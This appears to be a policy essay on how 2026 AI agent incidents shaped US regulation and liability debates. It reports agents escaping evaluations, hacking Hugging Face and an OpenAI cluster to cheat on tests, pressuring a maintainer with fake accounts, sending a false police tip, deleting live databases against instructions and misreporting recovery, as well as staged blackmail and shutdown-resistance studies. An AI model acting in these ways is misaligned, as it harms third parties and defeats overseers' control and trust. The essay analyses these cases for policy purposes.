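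The first signs had come in May, while OpenAI was still training its new models. Agents that should have been working alone began leaving messages for each other on an internal file service, and some used the service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the consequences in July did not know about the messages. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its tests.

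By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Many were stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers online. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Others turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters.

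Most of the agents already had the correct answers. They had read that the test would also check how an agent found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve any agent's score. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

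Hugging Face spotted the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. It knew by then that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model or whose (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It suspected that somebody had either stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used an open-weight model without any, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

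For five days, the public could know that an AI had carried out the attack but not that its developer had been running it, and the obvious suspect was a criminal. Hugging Face might eventually have identified the models as OpenAI's, but OpenAI did so itself. Without that admission, the event would probably have been treated as a cyberattack by unknown people, and any new rule might have been about hackers or open-weight models.

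The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### The other breakouts of 2026

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic's model Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left internet access on.

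In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database of real records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the third, a research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Its researchers now thought Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When they reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the target was real, it behaved much the same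 until the evidence was unambiguous.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), adds that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though no harm resulted.

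Meta and Google confirmed cases too, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. One Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

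At least four of the leading developers therefore had a breakout within one year. The first step from harm to regulation is that an incident occurs, and for small incidents of this kind that is close to certain.

### Why the blame had nowhere else to go

Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI filled almost every role that might have attracted blame. It had trained the models, chosen the test, reduced the safeguards and run the computers. In the bank-hacking experiments by Carro and Lagnado, participants gave the user a fair amount of blame even when he had asked only for money, but the July attack had no user. In several of the court cases, blame went to a driver, an airline or a lawyer who should have checked what the AI was doing. In July, OpenAI had that duty too.

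Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security experts had predicted it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators could focus on the company that ran the plant and largely leave the reactor's manufacturer alone. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had both developed the model and was running it, so regulators could not focus on the operator without also focusing on the developer.

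Details that came out later made OpenAI look worse. It had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI calculated that the version of the monitoring it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing. This resembles the bank experiments, where participants heavily blamed the developer that ignored its own test results.

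There was little case for blaming anyone or anything else. The agents had exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in another company's software, but nobody had known about some of them. Blaming the AI itself would have had no legal effect.

The incident lacked an angry victim like the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who sued and campaigned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI, because commercial models had refused to analyse the attack and his staff had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

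The incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute show how blame could have been spread among several organizations. Anthropic could have blamed Irregular, whose environment had the open connection, but it wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A company facing a large lawsuit might not do the same. The institute, a government body, had set up its own test and connected the model to the internet, so British ministers who wanted to blame the developer would have had to explain the government's role.

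Blame also does not guarantee legal responsibility. The law firm Gerstein Harrow and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, Duball reports. They allege that the hack broke California's computer fraud law and that the models' autonomy is no excuse. A criminal case would be harder, because nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face and the models that did it cannot be prosecuted. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written with human culprits in mind.

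### Why staged tests had moved fewer people

Researchers had watched models resist and deceive people in staged tests well before July 2026. The best-known example is Anthropic's blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

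In another 2025 test, the non-profit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model blocked its own shutdown in seven of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

These results made headlines but did not lead to federal rules. Kahn and Forlini write that people often shrugged off such predictions. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, told them that people had frequently dismissed the idea of AI acting against its users' wishes "as science fiction".

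Sceptics had reasonable grounds for doubt. Anthropic's researchers had written the story, deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. There was no victim, and some critics took the warnings for marketing because Anthropic also sold the model. The model might also have noticed that the story was fiction and played along, but the evidence is against this. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test.

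California's SB 53 makes the same distinction between staged and real misbehaviour. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count as a reportable incident only when it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

The reaction to the real incident was much faster. Members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Engagious's focus groups took the hack more seriously than warnings from AI executives. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

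Real misbehaviour persuades people partly because critics can't object that researchers staged it. But the events of 2026 confirmed only some of what the staged tests had suggested. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned task. None of the models was trying to avoid being shut down, as models did in the blackmail study. A sceptic could accept everything that happened in July and still doubt that models would scheme to protect themselves.

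Staged tests still matter politically because they create expertise that legislators can call on after a real event. Witnesses at a Senate hearing on the incidents included Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR. Staged tests can also show whether a problem persists. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

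### The first bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. In some emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or restrict a model. A company without a kill switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

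The bill would regulate frontier developers directly, but it doesn't fit the event well. OpenAI had no trouble stopping its agents once it knew what they were doing, and it began shutting down the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert. The problem was that the agents had been using Hugging Face credentials for the previous nine days without anyone in charge knowing. A government department cannot order a shutdown of something that nobody has reported. A duty to monitor tests or to act on early warnings would have been more useful.

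Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day with five cosponsors from both parties. It would require developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill can't have been a response to the hack, because its core came from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which had been circulating since June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance, because it would have overridden state AI laws.

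Little happened in August, when Congress is normally away. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. By 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing the leaders of Congress for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

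Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a kill switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three senators' proposals. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor.

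### Hawley's hearing and a liability plan

Hawley chaired a hearing on the incidents on 30 September. The day before, he had announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It would also state that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit a crime. This would address the problem of intent Ohm raised at the hearing.

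Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product, and that if a recklessly made product crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His examples were much worse than anything that had happened. Under the plan, OpenAI would be liable in the Hugging Face case as the designer, the deployer or both. But if a hospital's agent crashed its emergency room, the developer could argue that the hospital had deployed it recklessly.

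Ohm wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability on developers, so that victims would not have to prove recklessness. Hobbhahn recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, with a record of each agent's reasoning. His proposal would have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, while a check before public release would have missed it. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

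### Commitments that were "morally binding"

President Trump offered a different answer the day before the hearing. After a lunch at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls over their models, independent auditors and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. In a promise that clearly came from the summer's incidents, they also said they would work to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

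Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of the federal legislation that Trump opposes. The agreement initially had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold its first board committee review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

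This is more than the companies had promised before July, and deadlines make it easier to see if one fails to deliver. It also gives Trump and House leaders a reason to put off a law. Johnson & Johnson wanted federal packaging rules after the Tylenol poisonings to restore customers' confidence. The AI companies may hope that a voluntary document signed by the president will do the same, which would give them less reason to want a law.

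In a letter dated 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen had already told Senate leaders that voluntary promises would not be enough. The coalition asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits, and asked that stronger state laws not be overridden. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

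### The stronger proposals of December

By early December, Congress had three broader proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the narrower proposals of July and September.

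| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do to developers | Would it have applied before the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a kill switch; allow federal shutdown orders | Only if somebody had raised the alarm |
| Hawley's liability plan | Hawley (Republican) | Make them liable for reckless design | No, only afterwards |
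| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Outside evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before release | Probably not, because the main model was never meant for release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside companies; set safety standards; impose liability | Yes, because it covers internal use |

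The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

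As of 4 December, none of these proposals was law, so the Hugging Face incident had stopped at the last of the five steps from harm to regulation. It had passed the first four within days: it had happened, the public knew of AI's part in it, OpenAI had been blamed, and bills were ready or nearly so. People who imagine a warning shot can easily underestimate the chance of an outcome like this, because they tend to think about the event itself rather than whether legislators would pass a law.

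### Was it the incident or the resignation?

It is unclear whether the incident prompted these proposals. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026).

The timing gives some support to the view that Coxon had more influence than the hack. Apart from the two bills of 23 July, most of the activity in Congress came seven weeks or more after OpenAI's announcement, in the month that Coxon resigned. Most of AI's rise as a public priority in Navigator Research's polls also came after August. Some of the proposals also seem closer to Coxon's warning about extinction than to the Hugging Face hack. A ban on superintelligence and a limit on the growth of AI's abilities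 are natural responses to his warning, but nothing about the hack points specifically to either.

Judging by their content, the other responses seem to be reactions to the incidents. The companies' commitments mention hacking. Hawley's hearing was about attacks by AI agents, and his liability plan covers the damage agents cause. The Straits Times links the pressure on Trump's administration to the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Duball writes that the hack "ignited the latest safety push". The recess could also explain the quiet August, and disclosures continued until September, so the seven-week delay doesn't show that the hack had lost its effect.

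The hack and Coxon's warning probably both contributed to the rush of bills in September 2026. The coalition's letter of 16 September cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". Researchers had resigned from AI companies with public warnings before. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Hawley's witnesses, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, but no comparable rush of bills followed. Coxon's warning may have carried more weight because people had just seen models escape. Concern about the hack might have faded over the summer if nobody inside a company had told the public to keep worrying.

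Washington's position had also begun to change before either event, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and the government briefly restricted the company's newest models in June. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it followed other alarms. If he is right, regulation is unlikely to result from a single event, and a small incident may matter a great deal if it comes after several others.

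### The argument about China

The main argument in Congress against new rules is that they would help China. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott of Florida said "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must not fall behind. Both are Republicans, and their position is close to Trump's.

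The argument is strongest against rules that would slow American companies down, such as the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models improve, because China's developers would not have to obey them. It is much weaker against a duty to monitor tests, report incidents or keep records, which would take a developer little time. Losing control of a model can delay a developer far longer. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its upcoming models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. A rule that had prevented the incident might have left OpenAI further ahead.

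Some Republicans accept this. Moran, who cosponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", but that people must keep the ability to control it. At the hearing, Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting.

None of the bills has had a floor vote, so the effect of the argument about China is easier to see in who has not signed up. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor and would have set uniform national standards. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican behind any of December's three proposals. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who has great influence over what reaches the floor, stood beside Trump and the chief executives when they presented their voluntary commitments.

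China may not be the whole reason. MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, received some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a legislator who mentions China believes the argument or finds it convenient.

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues, so the new leaders could bring these bills to a vote. The bills would still need some Republican support to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The incident at Hugging Face has so far won over a few Republicans, but a law would need dozens unless Trump changed his mind.

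## When a customer's AI agent causes the damage

OpenAI had trained, tested and run the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it had hardly anyone else to blame. Most businesses get their AI agents through a longer chain. A software firm builds an agent on a frontier developer's model, and a customer buys the agent and connects it to its own files and accounts. If the agent then destroys something valuable, the customer, the software firm and the developer can each blame the others.

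### How likely a serious case is

Small cases are already common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from a high count, and the count doesn't measure severity. But some of the 2026 cases were bad for the people involved. Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. In October, an agent reportedly erased the finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a television contest, weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The editors had to start again from the raw footage.

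None of these incidents injured anyone. A disaster would need an agent with access to something that lives depend on, or the same error in many places at once, and both are becoming easier to imagine. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals worry about unauthorised agents exposing patients' information. Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, expects patients to send their own agents to book appointments, and thinks hospitals must either block them or build agents of their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). At a company of Amazon's size, one bad software release can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026). A case with serious injuries or very large losses seems likely within a few years.

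### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and then wrongly reported that he could not restore it (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation (NDTV, 2025).

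Replit had supplied both the agent and the database, so it was the obvious company to hold responsible for the loss. Fortune did not identify whose model the agent ran on in its article.

The chain was longer at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to work on a test version of the system. When a login failed, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the order to Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

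Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised safeguards had failed, but he blamed Railway more. Railway's system had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and he said nothing had warned him that a key made for managing web addresses could also delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower keys existed, but admitted that the company had not made the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay before any such deletion becomes final.

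Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. He had contacted lawyers, but recovering the data probably removed most of the loss he could have sued over. The rental firms had already spent a day rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Anthropic as the developer in the case and both Cursor and Crane as deployers.

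The model's developer did not have to apologise or pay in either case. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 was even less inclined to hold the developer responsible, and blamed the loss of its programme on "the human factor".

### A hospital loses its appointments

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a scheduling agent from a small software firm, which runs it on a frontier developer's model. A clerk asks the agent to clear up duplicate bookings. The agent deletes 60,000 appointments, their referral notes and the only recent backup. Staff need three weeks to rebuild the schedule, during which a cancer patient misses treatment and dies.

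The hospital would look first at its contract with the software firm. Business software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital paid $300,000 a year and lost $8 million, it would recover less than 4% of its loss under such a cap. Similarly, Delta Air Lines estimated that it lost about $500 million because of a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the firm's liability at less than $10 million. A Georgia judge has since let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could allow it to recover more than the cap.

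The hospital has no contract with the frontier developer. The software firm does, but it may have agreed in that contract to accept liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, complains that frontier developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Its model bill on product liability would void those clauses (Future of Life Institute).

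Contracts do not bind the patient's family, who could sue all three companies for negligence. The case against the hospital is simple, because it let an agent delete records and kept no copy out of the agent's reach. The software firm should perhaps have made the agent ask before deleting thousands of bookings. To win against the developer, the family would have to show that it should have foreseen this kind of failure and could reasonably have prevented it, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that. In California, a law called AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted on its own (Humanoid Liability). The three companies could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was more at fault.

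Suppose a jury awards the families of injured patients $10 million and divides the fault as in the table below, and the software firm can pay only $1 million before it goes bankrupt. The numbers are invented.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays, if each owes only its own share | Pays, if families can collect the whole award from anyone at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 60% | $6 million | $6 million |
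| Software firm | 30% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Frontier developer | 10% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Families receive | | $8 million | $10 million |

The last column assumes that the families seek the missing $2 million from the developer, as joint and several liability allows. Under that rule, a developer with a small share of the fault can end up with a large bill because it is the party that can pay. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends that Congress adopt the rule for AI and consider limiting powerful developers' ability to use contracts to avoid liability.

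A product liability claim against the developer would be more direct, since the family would not have to prove carelessness. In the Setzer case, a judge allowed the argument that Google was liable as the maker of a component, and the model is a component of the scheduling agent. But courts have not settled whether such software is a product, and product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are left to contract law. The family might therefore have a claim even though the hospital, whose loss is an $8 million bill, does not.

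A developer would also argue that the software firm had changed the product. The Future of Life Institute's bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Developers expect their business customers to add instructions and tools to a model, so the defence would probably fail under that wording.

Some proposals would let customers such as the hospital get out of the lawsuit. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, companies that use an AI system could be liable for misusing or modifying it, but could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)). The bill defines AI systems to include both standalone tools and those built into larger ones, so both the software firm and the frontier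 developer might count as developers.

Lawyers sometimes suggest treating an AI agent as an employee. That would shift the blame to the hospital as the employer, because an employer must pay for an employee's entire share of fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. The comparison is awkward, though, since an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI has no legal duties to break (Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*).

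Regulators would probably start with the hospital too. Federal health privacy rules require the hospital to keep retrievable copies of electronic patient records, and the Department of Health and Human Services can fine it if it doesn't. The rules also apply to the software firm, and to the developer if it processes patient records on the firm's behalf. But they govern how companies look after data, and don't require anyone to test whether a model deletes things against instructions. The Food and Drug Administration could do little, because a 2016 law removed appointment-scheduling software from its authority over medical devices.

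The Federal Trade Commission could act against the developer, though its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, seems to want a narrow role. He said in September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and suggested that the commission's existing powers could cover AI developers. Two years earlier, he had opposed a case against an AI writing service, arguing that its customers' possible misuse did not make the company liable (Brinsa (2026), *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The same day, he supported a case against a company that had exaggerated what its AI could do. He would therefore be more likely to act against a frontier developer that had advertised its model as safe for hospital records than against one that had made no such claim.

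The most likely new rule after this accident would therefore require hospitals to keep backups that agents can't reach, or to have a person approve large deletions.

### What would carry the blame upstream

If 200 hospitals lost their appointments in the same week, most people would look for a common cause instead of blaming 200 separate IT departments. That cause might still be the software firm that supplied the agent, so the model's developer would face serious blame only if agents from several firms failed together, for example after an update to the model they shared. Someone would also have to notice the pattern. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), and reports from many hospitals could reveal a common cause that no single hospital could see.

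Even if the developer is clearly at fault, regulation might not follow. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. The company was plainly to blame, and one of its executives apologised at a hearing in Congress, but Congress passed no law regulating software makers.

A known defect would also help shift blame to the model's developer, as it did in the bank-hacking experiments, but only if the defect is in the model. Crane pointed out that a Cursor employee publicly admitted in December 2025 that a mode meant to restrict the agent had a critical bug, which is evidence against Cursor, not Anthropic. Claude Code is different because Anthropic makes both the agent and the model. In a separate case in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it erased a year of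 his lecture notes. Cross reports that he recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept older versions. More deletions like this would make it harder for Anthropic to call the next one unforeseeable.

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both ignored clear instructions, which sounds like the strongest evidence against a model's maker, but the blame went to the companies that sold the agent or hosted the data. Crane himself concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems around it must enforce the limits. Investigators could test whether the model was at fault by replaying the hospital's logs with several models. If the original model deleted the records in 30 of 100 replays and its rivals did so in one or two, the hospital would have a much better case against the developer.

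### Dividing reckless design from reckless deployment

Senator Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. By 1 October he had introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that covers the operators and developers of agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill concerns hacking, so it might not apply to the hospital, where the agent had permission to open the records. The PocketOS deletion is closer to hacking, because the agent used a key that nobody had given it for the task.

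If the same split applied to the hospital, the result would depend on who knew about the danger and ignored it, which is roughly what recklessness means in law.

| What investigators find | Who would be liable under the split |
|---|---|
| The hospital ignored the software firm's advice to block deletions | Hospital, for reckless deployment |
| The software firm removed a confirmation step after earlier deletions | Software firm, probably for reckless design |
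| The developer's tests had shown the model deleting data against instructions, and it released the model without a warning or a fix | Frontier developer, for reckless design |
| All three made ordinary mistakes | Nobody, though they could still be liable for negligence |

The split sorts a chain of three companies into two categories. The software firm both designed the agent and deployed the model, so it could fall into either category, and the hospital and the developer would each have a reason to push as much responsibility as possible onto it. The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice, so a legislature that adopted the split might find that it rarely applied.

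### Who could have prevented it

The case for putting the duty on deployers is that they know what the agent can access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The developer doesn't know, for example, that this hospital keeps its backups beside its appointments. Simple precautions by the companies closer to the data would also have worked with any model, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does. Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, similarly tells hospitals that they need to authorise AI systems strictly. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all.

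Supporters of regulating the developer reply that only the developer can change the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. If a model tends to delete things when it gets stuck, thousands of customers must each guard against it, and some will fail, whereas the developer could reduce the tendency for all of them. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts this argument for some risks, such as a model reproducing private data from its training. Customers also can't always block deletions, because a scheduling agent, for example, has to cancel appointments to do its job.

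Both arguments are partly right, because only the hospital can limit the damage from a bad decision and only the developer can make bad decisions rarer. After a single accident, the first argument is likely to prevail, because investigators can see that the backup was missing, while a model's general tendencies show up only across many cases.

The bills already in Congress would support either response. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which followed the Hugging Face hack, would have a federal standards agency write guidance for organisations that deploy agents, including on tamper-proof logs of what the agents do (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A developer's own models carried out that hack, so a bill about deployers would fit a hospital accident better. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue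 developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The dead patient's family would want the CLAIM Act, and the hospital might well support it too, since a claim against the developer would draw some attention away from the hospital's backups.

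## A cyberattack on critical infrastructure

When somebody uses a model to shut off a city's water, the attacker is the obvious culprit, and the developer attracts much less attention. In the hospital example, nobody meant any harm, so three companies were left arguing over who was at fault. Hackers were attacking water, power and fuel supplies long before they had AI, so there is a good record of how governments respond.

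### How likely visible harm is

In late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews restored the water within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. Hackers had targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and there were also outages in New Jersey and Michigan, according to McLaughlin (2026), *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 targeted systems nationwide in July (SecureWorld, 2026, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*).

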